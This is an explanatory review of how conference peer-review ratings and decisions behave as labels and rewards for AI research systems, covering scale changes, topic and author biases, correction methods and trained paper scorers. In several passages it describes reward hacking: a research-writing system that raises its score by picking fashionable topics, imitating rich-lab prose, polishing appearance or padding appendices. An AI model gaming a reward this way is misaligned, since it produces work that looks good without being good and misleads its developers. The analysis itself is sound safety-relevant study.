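The 2020 form shows how much the mean rating depends on which scores reviewers can choose. According to the counts in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), the mean was 5.43 in 2018, 4.42 in 2020 and 5.36 in 2021. Submissions are unlikely to have become a full point worse for one year. Reviewers could not give a 4 or a 5 in 2020, and those scores made up 43 per cent of ratings in 2021.

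The description attached to each score also varies between years and conferences. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* notes that ICLR moved its descriptions to different scores in 2022, which makes any fixed cut-off stricter in the early years than in the later ones. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) gives its AI reviewers scales in which a 5 at NeurIPS 2022 means "borderline accept", while the threshold for acceptance at ICLR 2023 is 6.

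Ratings fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. Xu and colleagues report median ratings for ten fast-growing topics, which fell on average from 5.46 to 4.29, and for ten stagnant ones, which fell from 4.97 to 4.22. According to Paper Copilot, the average rejected paper in 2025 had a mean rating of 4.77, higher than the 2026 median in all twenty topics.

Most of the drop probably comes from a new rating scale and a reset of scores, not from the papers. If reviewers had recorded their 2025 opinions on the 2026 scale, with 0, 2 and 4 in place of 1, 3 and 5, the mean rating would have fallen from 5.17 to 4.63. The reset, which followed a security failure, probably lowered it further. In November 2025 somebody used a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors and reviewers, and reviewers then faced threats and pressure to change their scores. In response, ICLR returned every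 rating to its value before the authors' replies. In the previous round 23 per cent of ratings had risen after the replies, each by at least a point, so the reset would take off roughly another 0.2 points. Together, the new scale and the reset could explain the whole fall in the stagnant topics and about two-thirds of it in the growing ones.

Because of the reset, the 2026 ratings should be first impressions of the submitted paper, which are usually the hardest ratings to get. (*Who Pays for Open Review?* describes its 2026 ratings as the scores after discussion, but ICLR's own account contradicts this.) The 2026 decisions are less typical, because ICLR assigned new area chairs and told them to infer how the discussions would have ended.

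The scale for 2027 runs from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Of 125,031 initial reviews, 18.9 per cent gave a 1, 57.5 per cent a 2, 22.1 per cent a 3 and 1.5 per cent a 4. Guo found that one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the mean of the other two, though these reviewers had not yet discussed the papers. Rescaling the scores to run from 1 to 10 would make them look like the older ratings but would not restore the distinctions that reviewers could no longer record.

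### Fashionable topics

The fast-growing topics had at most five papers each in 2023. One is test-time scaling, which means letting a model compute longer before it answers. The stagnant topics include graph neural networks and transfer learning.

In 2025 ICLR accepted an average of 40.5 per cent of papers in fast-growing topics and 27.5 per cent in stagnant ones. In 2026 the rates were 32.5 and 24.6 per cent, so the gap fell from 13 points to 8. (The audit's text gives a gap of 16 points for 2025, but its table gives 13.) Test-time scaling grew from 34 papers to 323, and its acceptance rate fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent.

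These figures don't prove that reviewers reward fashion, because the first people to enter a promising area may write better papers than those who follow. The 2025 data are consistent with this, since new topics had higher ratings as well as higher acceptance rates. In 2026 the two groups had nearly equal median ratings, but their quality may still have differed. Xu and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

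Both explanations create the same problem for a reward model. If it were trained on the 2025 round, it would learn that papers on test-time scaling do well. An AI system could then raise its score by choosing that topic, even after the advantage at the conference had mostly disappeared. An advantage can also reverse, as in graph and geometry learning, where the acceptance rate went from 4.9 points above the conference average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026.

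### Who wrote the paper

ICLR reviewers could see authors' names in 2017 but not from 2018 onwards. Manzoor and Shah (2020) used this change in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* to estimate how much the names affected ratings. In 2017, papers with at least one author at an institution in the United States or Canada had a mean rating 0.665 points above that of other papers. In 2018 the gap was 0.297. If nothing else altered the gap, showing the names raised the North American group's ratings by about 0.37 points relative to other papers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69. The gap did not change significantly between 2018 and 2019 or between 2019 and 2020, when names stayed hidden.

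Other evidence on affiliation is mixed. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) analyses an experiment at a data-mining conference in which some reviewers could see authors' names and others could not. Manzoor and Shah report that the study found no significant link between an American affiliation and the ratings of reviewers who saw names. *Who Pays for Open Review?* cites the same experiment as evidence that visible names help well-known researchers and prestigious institutions. These findings can both be true because prestige and nationality are different. The experiment sensibly used the blinded reviewers' opinions to control for a paper's quality, but the opinions of two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38.

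Findings on gender also conflict. Manzoor and Shah compared papers whose authors all appeared to be men with the rest, and found that hiding names narrowed the score gap by 0.07 points. The confidence interval runs from a widening of 0.24 to a narrowing of 0.39, so the data are consistent with no effect and with an effect as large as affiliation's. *An Open Review of OpenReview* reported a gender gap in outcomes at ICLR, but this doesn't by itself show that reviewers responded to names.

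Double-blind reviewing can also fail to hide who wrote a paper, because ICLR lets authors post their papers online before review. *Who Pays for Open Review?* compares 2026 submissions that were online before review with those that were not, and places each author's institution in one of ten prestige tiers. A one-tier increase in the authors' average was associated with a rating 0.050 points higher for papers that were not online and 0.071 points higher for those that were. From the bottom tier to the top, the differences are 0.45 and 0.64 points, respectively.

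The 0.19-point difference is a plausible upper limit on the effect of visible names, since authors who post early also tend to come from more prestigious institutions. When the calculation uses only the first author's institution, the difference shrinks to 0.06 points and could be chance. The 0.45 points that remain when names are hidden may reflect better papers, reviewers' preferences for the kind of work prestigious institutions do, or both.

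### How the bias reaches a model that sees no names

Deleting authors' names from the training papers doesn't remove the bias from the ratings. Suppose that reviewers give a bonus *b* to papers from a favoured group. Let *Z* be 1 for those papers and 0 for others, and let *q* be a paper's true quality. A model trained with squared error on the text *x* then learns

$$E[r \mid x] = E[q \mid x] + b\,P(Z=1 \mid x)$$

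The last term is the bonus multiplied by the probability, given the text, that the authors belong to the group. If *b* is 0.37, and the group writes 90 per cent of papers reporting experiments on thousands of processors but 40 per cent of papers using a single processor, the first kind of paper gets about 0.19 points more for the same quality. A system trained against this score could score higher by describing its work the way a rich laboratory would.

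A model may also learn who wrote a paper. ICLR reveals every paper's authors after review, so downloaded files can contain their names. Guo found that even without those names, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 out of 60 decided ICLR papers from the title alone, and it gave no wrong names.

Mentioning an author's reputation in a prompt can raise the score a language model gives a paper. *Who Pays for Open Review?* tested five models on 600 submissions, changing only the author description. Four of them rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher with over 100,000 citations instead of a less established one. A developer who uses a prompted judge to label extra papers should therefore remove names first, though this won't correct what the judge has learned elsewhere.

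### What the corrections repair and what they erase

An invented example with two fields shows how the usual corrections work. Reviewers add one point to the score of every paper in the fashionable field and nothing in the other, but the fashionable papers also deserve scores one point higher on average.

| Paper | True quality | Rating | After mean shift | Rating minus field's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
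| Fashionable 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | +1.5 |
| Fashionable 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Fashionable 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Fashionable 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1.5 |
| Unfashionable 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | +0.5 |
| Unfashionable 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Unfashionable 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Unfashionable 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2.5 |

With the raw ratings, Unfashionable 1 ties with Fashionable 3, although it is a point better.

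**Shifting every group to the same mean.** This is how Wang and colleagues combined conferences in LigBench. With $\mu_v$ as the mean of the paper's own conference and $\mu_{\text{all}}$ as the mean of all papers, the shifted score is

$$\hat{s} = s - \mu_v + \mu_{\text{all}}$$

On Wang and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5, ratings averaged 2.740 at ICLR 2024, 2.918 at NeurIPS 2024 and 2.825 overall. Shifting each venue's average to the overall average adds 0.085 points to every ICLR 2024 paper and subtracts 0.093 from every NeurIPS 2024 paper. The two-field example shows how the shifted scores can fail to reflect "intrinsic quality", although Wang and colleagues say they do reflect it.

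The two fields in the example have mean ratings of 6.5 and 4.5, so the shift lowers ratings in the first by a point and raises those in the second by the same amount. This removes the reviewers' bonus, but it also erases the real difference between the fields. Fashionable 1, the better paper, now ties with Unfashionable 1. Applied to years instead of fields, the same shift would erase any real improvement in research over time.

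Standardising gives every field the same spread of ratings as well as the same mean. When Xu and colleagues standardised ratings within each ICLR area, 79 per cent of the spread in acceptance rates across areas remained, so the areas differ in more than how generously reviewers score and how widely their ratings vary.

In *NAIPv2*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a model by comparing papers only within a field and year. Their dataset, NAIDv2, has 24,276 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025. They turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, grouped papers with similar numbers, and paired papers only if they shared both a group and a year.

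They combined ratings with reviewers' confidence to decide which paper in a pair was better. They treated each rating as a noisy measurement of the paper's quality, with less noise when the reviewer was more confident, and took the mean of the resulting probability distribution. Apart from the limits at the ends of the scale, this is a mean weighted by 1/σ², as in Zahorodnii and colleagues' method, but with σ set by the reviewer's stated confidence instead of their record. If σ were inversely proportional to confidence, Paper A from the earlier ICLR example would score 4.95, compared with 5.33 under ordinary confidence weighting and 5.75 under a plain mean.

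Zhao and colleagues trained with the usual pairwise loss, starting mostly with pairs that were far apart and gradually adding closer ones. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) handles close pairs more simply, by dropping those whose ratings differ by less than a set amount.

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on 1,029 submissions from 2025. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one.

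| How papers were grouped for pairing | AUC |
|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.739 |
| Year only | 0.736 |
| Field only | 0.753 |
| Field and year | 0.782 |
| Keywords | 0.556 |

Keywords did badly because they split the papers into so many small groups that few pairs remained. Replacing the confidence-based label with the plain mean lowered the AUC from 0.782 to 0.753, which supports using confidence more strongly than its weak link to review quality would suggest. But a standard confidence-weighted average reached only 0.754. The confidence-based label is so similar in form to this average that the size of its gain is surprising, and the experiment needs to be repeated.

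A higher AUC doesn't show that grouping removed bias, because the test compares accepted and rejected papers across all fields, and a model that had learned which fields ICLR favours would score higher. The improvement more likely comes from pairing papers on similar subjects, which trains a model to use differences other than the subject.

In the two-field example, grouping keeps 12 of the 28 pairs, and all 12 labels are correct. It discards the 16 pairs that cross fields, so the model can't learn from the data whether either field is better. Adding 10 points to the model's score for every unfashionable paper would leave the training loss unchanged. The model will still give papers from different fields scores that look comparable, but the gap between the fields' scores comes from how the network happens to generalise.

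**Using a separate threshold for each field.** This method measures how far a paper's rating is above or below the rating at which papers in its field have an even chance of acceptance. Xu and colleagues fit a curve to the decisions in each topic and solve for that point:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s), \qquad \hat{\tau} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

*Funding the runners-up* does the same for each year, which handles changes of scale without assuming that every year's papers were equally good.

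Suppose the area chairs in the example know about the one-point bonus and set thresholds of 6.5 in the fashionable field and 5.5 in the other. Subtracting the thresholds removes the bonus and keeps the real difference, as the last column of the example table shows. This works only because the area chairs were right about the bonus. If they used 6.5 for both fields, the subtraction would leave the whole bonus in place. If they accepted half the papers in each field, the thresholds would be 6.5 and 4.5, and the result would match the mean shift.

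Subtracting each topic's threshold from its papers' ratings could make a bias worse, even if the differences between thresholds are real. After adjusting for year, Xu and colleagues found the lowest threshold, 4.94, for topics about step-by-step reasoning in language models, and the highest, 5.75, for activation functions, a long-established part of neural networks. Subtracting these thresholds would give a reasoning paper 0.81 points more than an activation-function paper with the same rating. This is correct if reviewers are harsher on reasoning papers, but if area chairs simply favour those papers, it would add that bias to the adjusted scores.

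Pairing papers within a field and year is the safest default when an AI system makes several attempts at the same research question, because any constant added to the field's scores cancels out. If the system chooses its own topic, the developer also needs judgements that connect fields, such as ratings of the same papers by reviewers from two fields, or rankings by authors who have submitted papers in both.

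## What models trained on these labels recover, and how much data they need

In a study published in October 2026, Konan and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from such noisy and biased labels. They trained PaperScorer, a family of small models, on conference decisions without using any ratings or reviews.

### Removing the giveaways

Konan and colleagues found that earlier collections, like camera-ready files, contained clues to whether a paper had been accepted. In the ICLR 2022 papers released with the AI Scientist, an automated research system, every accepted paper showed its authors' names and almost no rejected paper did. In the 2024 data for DeepReview, a model trained to write reviews, 79 per cent of accepted papers contained leftover typesetting code, compared with 41 per cent of rejected ones.

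For their own ICLR collection, they took the last anonymous version of each paper from the 2020–2023, 2025 and 2026 rounds. They removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements, code links and everything from the reference list onwards. The collection has 24,888 papers, half of them accepted. They dropped 2024 because OpenReview had only camera-ready files for that year's accepted papers. Blanking out the names in those files didn't help, because the author block had pushed the introduction down the page, and a model reading images of the pages still did suspiciously well.

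The arXiv collection is larger but has weaker labels. Konan and colleagues searched the source files of about 434,000 machine-learning papers for conference templates, removed author details and recompiled each paper in the anonymous format. If a paper used a conference's template but wasn't on its list of accepted papers, they labelled it an implied reject. The balanced collection has 83,656 papers from NeurIPS, the vision conference CVPR, AAAI and others.

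Requiring a conference's template improves on PeerRead's rule, which relied on posting dates, because authors who format a paper for a conference probably mean to submit it there. But authors uploaded most of the accepted papers after review, so the labels still partly reflect revision rather than quality.

### What training adds

PaperScorer starts from Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One version reads extracted text and another reads page images. Konan and colleagues compared both versions with general models not trained on accept/reject decisions, using recent held-out papers, half of them accepted. In the table, AUC is the chance that an accepted paper outscores a rejected one.

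| Model | ICLR accuracy | ICLR AUC | Correlation with ICLR ratings | arXiv accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5, text | 49.9% | 0.496 | 0.00 | 53.0% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5, images | 54.1% | 0.551 | 0.10 | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, images | 65.6% | 0.672 | 0.39 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, images | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.38 | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5, images | 63.4% | 0.692 | 0.40 | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | 61.2% | 0.711 | 0.44 | 60.7% |
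| DeepReview-14B, text | 64.9% | 0.667 | 0.38 | 61.6% |
| PaperScorer trained on ICLR, text | 66.0% | 0.721 | 0.47 | 59.5% |
| PaperScorer trained on ICLR, images | 68.3% | 0.736 | 0.48 | 64.2% |
| PaperScorer trained on arXiv, text | 62.0% | 0.656 | 0.33 | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer trained on arXiv, images | 60.7% | 0.653 | 0.33 | 77.5% |

Comparing Qwen2.5 before and after training gives the clearest evidence that the labels contain a usable signal. Before training, the text model accepted 99.9 per cent of the ICLR papers, and its scores ranked them no better than chance. With two examples of rejected papers in the prompt, it rejected about 98 per cent, and its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. After training on about 21,000 papers, it ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 72 per cent of the time.

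The lead over strong general models is much smaller. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the image model's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro on ICLR runs from 0.4 to 7.3 percentage points. When ranking papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could open the text and page images as needed, came within 0.025 of PaperScorer's AUC. Sonnet's accuracy was poor mainly because it rejected nearly three-quarters of the papers. Newer general models may already have closed the gap.

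Weak general models are no substitute, however. *Paper Circle* (Kumar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) prompted several open models to review 50 ICLR 2024 papers, and no model's scores correlated above 0.25 with the human scores.

Konan and colleagues also gave Claude PaperScorer's prediction as a starting point for writing reviews. Claude's accuracy on 500 ICLR papers rose from 63.0 to 70.6 per cent, but rejecting every paper would have scored 70, since 70 per cent were rejections. PaperScorer alone scored 69.6, so Claude's own reading of the papers added about one percentage point. In a separate test, adding AI-written reviews to the image model's input made it slightly less accurate.

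PaperScorer errs most often on papers with middling ratings. Every model in the study was close to chance on these, and accuracy was lowest between the 40th and 50th percentiles of a round's ratings. All the models recognised the lowest-rated papers fairly well, but only PaperScorer was also accurate on the highest-rated ones, where the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Gemini dropped. Accuracy on the highest-rated papers is probably the most valuable thing the training added, since general models can already spot the weakest papers.

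Label noise may explain the dip in the middle. PaperScorer's confidence still indicates which predictions to trust. The model was at least 70 per cent confident on about a third of the ICLR papers, and right on nearly 80 per cent of those.

Leaving borderline papers out of the training data didn't reliably improve accuracy. Konan and colleagues kept only accepted papers from the top 40 per cent of ratings and rejected papers from the bottom 40 per cent. With all six rounds in the training data, this changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, depending on the model and test year, so the noisy labels near the cut-off were evidently doing little harm.

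### Are decisions better labels than ratings?

PaperScorer was trained only on accept-or-reject decisions, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with reviewers' average ratings. DeepReview-14B, which was trained on the reviews themselves, reached 0.38. This difference does not establish that a model learns more about ratings from decisions than from the ratings themselves.

The comparison can't show that, because almost everything else about the two systems differs. PaperScorer's best model reads page images and DeepReview reads text, although the text version of PaperScorer still leads by 0.47 to 0.38. DeepReview's training data stopped at ICLR 2024, while PaperScorer was trained and tested on different papers from the same 2025 and 2026 rounds. DeepReview simulates four reviewers, checks their claims and writes a meta-review before deciding, while PaperScorer answers with one word. If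 DeepReview learned to use the typesetting code left in its training data, it would have lost that help on Konan and colleagues' cleaned papers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.44 without training on decisions or reviews for this task, so DeepReview's lower figure is probably due more to DeepReview itself than to the use of ratings as labels. A fair test would be to train the same model twice on the same papers, once on decisions and once on mean ratings.

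Both of PaperScorer's main results suggest that it recovers somewhat more than half of what a perfect predictor could. If the accuracy ceiling is 75 to 80 per cent, its accuracy of 68.3 per cent is 61 to 73 per cent of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Its correlation of 0.48 is about 60 per cent of the rough limit of 0.77 to 0.81 set by reviewer noise.

### How far a word count gets

Before training any large model, Konan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 60 features that a simple program can count. These include the paper's length, the number of publication years it mentions (a rough count of its references), the density of mathematical notation and the frequency of words such as "novel". The regression predicted ICLR decisions with 61.1 per cent accuracy and arXiv labels with 62.5 per cent. On ICLR, it beat the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepReview (59.7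 per cent) and roughly matched Claude (61.2 per cent).

Paper length was the strongest predictor in both collections. On ICLR its standardised coefficient was 0.47, so a paper one standard deviation longer than another had about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance, other features being equal. More sentences in the abstract, a more varied vocabulary and more references to figures were also associated with acceptance, and long sentences with rejection.

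On ICLR, the regression beats guessing by 11.1 points and PaperScorer beats guessing by 18.3. Reading the paper therefore adds only about 7 points to what counting can achieve, compared with 15 on arXiv.

This doesn't prove that PaperScorer mostly measures length. Longer papers often contain more experiments, which are a good reason to accept a paper, and a model could detect the experiments without using length itself. Authors may also have added some of the extra material for their reviewers. When Konan and colleagues added paper statistics such as length to PaperScorer's input, its accuracy barely changed, so it had probably picked up that information already. Testing it on accepted and rejected papers of equal length would show how accurate it is when length can't help.

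A paper's appearance also seems to matter. The image model beat the text model by 2.3 points on ICLR and 3.3 on arXiv. The researchers also shrank each paper's first ten pages into a single image. The original Qwen model could transcribe about 80 per cent of the text from full-size pages but only about 30 per cent from the shrunken ones. Yet a PaperScorer model trained on the shrunken pages lost just 2.2 points of accuracy.

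Konan and colleagues suggest that the model responds partly to a paper's overall look, though they can't rule out that it relies on the text that remains readable. If they are right, this is a problem for a reward model, because making a paper look polished is far easier than improving its research.

### How many papers are enough?

Training on more papers improves performance, but using a larger model barely helps. Versions of PaperScorer with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored within 2 points of each other on ICLR, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. A newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than the older one.

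On arXiv, increasing the training set from about 21,000 papers to 71,000 raised the image model's accuracy from 71.5 to 77.5 per cent and the text model's from 71.7 to 74.2 per cent. That is roughly 3.4 points per doubling of the training set for images and 1.4 for text. On ICLR, Konan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they trained on half, three-quarters and then all of the data.

A test of how well the models keep up with new papers provides another estimate for ICLR.

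| Training rounds | Images, 2025 papers | Images, 2026 papers | Text, 2025 papers | Text, 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 and 2025 | 68.1% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
| The same plus 2026 | 70.9% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% |

Adding the 2026 round enlarged the collection from about 15,000 papers to 25,000. Accuracy on 2025 papers rose by 2.8 points for images and 1.1 for text, or about 3.8 and 1.5 points per doubling of the collection. These rates are close to the arXiv rates, but each year has fewer than 1,000 test papers, so the agreement could be due to chance.

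If the image model gains about 3.5 points each time its training data doubles, it would need roughly 15,000 balanced ICLR papers to match Gemini 3 Flash. With 5,000 it would score about 60 per cent, no better than the word counts. Reaching a ceiling of 75 to 80 per cent would take four to ten times as many papers as Konan and colleagues had, and the gains would presumably shrink as the data grew. ICLR can't supply that many soon, because the collection already includes nearly every accepted paper from its six rounds.

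These estimates are for predicting decisions with a small model. A developer who starts from a stronger model might need fewer papers, since a model that already ranks papers well has less to learn.

Konan and colleagues conclude that models trained on papers through 2025 transfer poorly to 2026, and they expect such models to need regular retraining. Their results only partly support this. The image model trained without 2026 papers scored 68.1 per cent on 2025 papers and 62.6 on 2026 papers. But even with 2026 papers in the training data, it scored 4.4 points lower on 2026 than on 2025, and the text model gained almost nothing on 2026 from the newer data. Adding the 2026 papers also improved accuracy on 2025 papers, where outdated training data can't have been the problem.

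Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the 2026 round being harder to predict. ICLR reset its ratings and replaced its area chairs that year after the security failure. The gap between the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers was also the smallest in the collection, at 1.44 points. Retraining every year is still sensible, but the 2026 results are weak evidence that reviewers' standards change that quickly.

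### Other conferences and other sciences

A reward model will often have to score papers unlike those it was trained on. PaperScorer trained on ICLR was 73.9 per cent accurate on the 105 arXiv test papers that used ICLR's template. On the full arXiv test set, its accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent, and it correctly classified only half of the accepted papers. The model trained on the large arXiv collection was 60.7 per cent accurate on ICLR.

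Konan and colleagues found that moving the cut-off only replaced one kind of error with the other, and they conclude that the models' rankings fail on unfamiliar papers. That is too pessimistic about the ICLR-trained image model, which ranked accepted papers above rejected ones almost as well on arXiv (AUC 0.719) as on ICLR (0.736). The arXiv-trained image model had an AUC of only 0.653 on ICLR, below every strong general model in the table.

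The arXiv labels are the most likely reason for this difference. Training on 3.4 times as many arXiv papers raised the image model's accuracy by 6 points on arXiv but only 0.9 points on ICLR, where the text model got slightly worse. The models mostly learned something specific to the arXiv collection from the additional papers.

The results for AAAI, a general artificial-intelligence conference, support the same conclusion. PaperScorer was right on nearly 90 per cent of AAAI papers, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini were close to chance. Human committees disagree with each other too often for 90 per cent to be a plausible measure of how well the model judges quality. The researchers checked that accepted and rejected AAAI papers were equally long, but the model's accuracy may come from some other difference in how the two groups entered the collection. Until someone identifies any such difference,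 the 77.5 per cent on arXiv is less trustworthy than the 68.3 per cent on ICLR.

All of these papers are about machine learning. There is less evidence on other sciences, and it is less direct. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write reviews and tested it on 130 manuscripts from computer science, 80 from biology and 24 from the physical sciences. Its reviews scored significantly higher in computer science than in biology (t = 3.07, p = 0.003), a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations. Scores in the physical sciences fell in between, but there were too few papers for a firm comparison.

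Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that the cause is their training data, which came largely from NeurIPS and language-processing conferences. That is plausible, but other programs scored the reviews by checking whether they covered topics such as methods and results, and those programs could also work better on computer science. The experiment also measured how well the model writes reviews, and a model could write a thin review of a biology paper and still rank the paper correctly.

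*FIRSTPASS* (2026) gives a reason to expect that models trained on machine-learning reviews will have trouble in other fields. Such a model has learned to criticise ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, but its training data lacks biologists' requests for contamination controls and chemists' questions about how a spectrum was interpreted. *FIRSTPASS* offers 3,668 multi-round exchanges between authors and reviewers at *Nature Communications* as training data. Like other data from that journal, the collection should contain few if any papers that the journal finally rejected.

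Another way to cover more sciences is to use citations instead of reviews. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge on 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, and the label favours the more cited one. This method supplies far more comparisons than any review archive could, but the labels reflect popularity and have all the faults of citations as a measure of quality.

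### Judging proposals without training

An automated research system would save the most money by rejecting bad ideas before running any experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models could do this without seed data. Because review archives contain finished papers, it turned the papers back into proposals for the test.

The dataset started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026, which were filtered to papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely on soundness. Papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more were labeled "high", those with a mean of 2 or less were labeled "low", and the rest were dropped. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out all results. Other models checked the extracted claims against the paper. The final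 set has 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals.

One of the low-soundness proposals suggests replacing a standard component of neural networks with the absolute-value function. The only planned test was on MNIST, a very easy dataset of handwritten digits, with the generated images judged by eye. Reviewers gave the proposal a mean soundness of 1.

Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to label each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to choose "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous.

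| Model | Low-soundness approved, standard | High-soundness approved, standard | Low-soundness approved, strict | High-soundness approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 16.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
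| GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 98.4% | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Mean | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0 per cent of the low-soundness proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9 per cent, but the models then rejected most of the good proposals too. With both groups weighted equally, average accuracy was 59 per cent with the standard prompt and 58 per cent with the strict one. Overall, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling good proposals from low-soundness ones. Some models did improve, including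 Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 63 to 69 per cent, but GPT-5.4 fell from 70 to 50 per cent because it rejected everything.

The labels came from reviewers who had read the results, so a proposal labelled unsound could have looked sound before the experiments were run. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

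The experts were harsher than the original reviewers. The study's percentages imply that they called 241 of the 327 proposals unsound and agreed with the reviewer-based label on 260, or 80 per cent. They rejected 50 of the 119 proposals whose finished papers had scored well for soundness, but approved only 17 of the 208 whose papers had scored badly. A good paper evidently includes reassuring information that its proposal lacks, so a score learned from finished papers may not work for proposals.

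Larger models didn't solve the problem. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 to 35 billion parameters made models more likely to approve both sound and unsound proposals. A system that looked up related literature still approved 66 per cent of the unsound proposals at its best-balanced setting. The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. It was less sensitive to subtler flaws.

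General models can also be too harsh. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini rejected too many finished ICLR papers by default. The direction of the error seems to depend on the question and the material. SoundnessBench records verdicts rather than scores, so it shows that these models are poor filters but gives less evidence about how well they could rank competing proposals.

*Ideation Arena* (2026) comes closer to testing ranking than earlier studies did. It collected over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers, who compared pairs of proposals without knowing which system had written them. Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' preferences on overall quality 59.5 to 72.6 per cent of the time, with most in the low to middle 60s. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60 per cent. Two NeurIPS committees would order a random pair of finished papers the same way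 only about 70 per cent of the time, so the best AI judges may not be far behind people.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper presents as evidence that they are a reasonable substitute for experts. Comparing these figures with 0.56 slightly favors the AI judges, because an average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's. A third expert of the same quality would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average. With only 50 proposals, though, the gap between the AI judges and such an expert could easily be due to chance.

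Novelty looks harder for AI models to judge. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) had six models rate 1,381 research ideas that already had human novelty scores, and the models tended to avoid both ends of the five-point scale. A reward based on such ratings would have a narrower range, but it could still rank the ideas in the right order.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared how experts and AI judges chose the less obvious research questions in 50 samples. Experts preferred questions from human-written papers, while AI judges preferred questions written by GPT-5.5. If that preference is consistent, a system trained to maximize such a judge's score would learn to write more questions that experts find obvious, and its score would keep rising.

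Human labels for proposals would help detect and correct this, but the archives yield few. Ho and colleagues' filters kept about 3 per cent of the submissions they started with. Looser filters would keep more, but the labels would be noisier and would still describe how the finished paper turned out.

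## Using the trained score as a reward

Developers can use review scores in reinforcement learning in two ways. They can reward a reviewer model for giving each paper the rating that people gave it, or reward a research-writing model for producing papers that a trained reviewer model rates highly. Wu and colleagues discuss both under the same heading in their survey, but errors in the scores do far more damage when they are used to train the research-writing model.

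A reviewer model is trained on a fixed set of real papers. If people overrated one of them, that paper makes the model's scores slightly less accurate, and random errors on other papers mostly cancel this out. A writer model trained to raise those scores, in contrast, produces the papers being scored. If the reviewer model overrates papers with long appendices, every change that lengthens the appendix earns more reward, and the next round of training starts from longer appendices. Training in effect searches for the reviewer model's mistakes, so a mistake that affected hardly any paper in the archive can affect the score of everything the writer produces.

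### Rewarding a reviewer for matching people

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reviewer with a reward that peaks when its predicted rating $\hat{s}$ equals the average human rating $s$:

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

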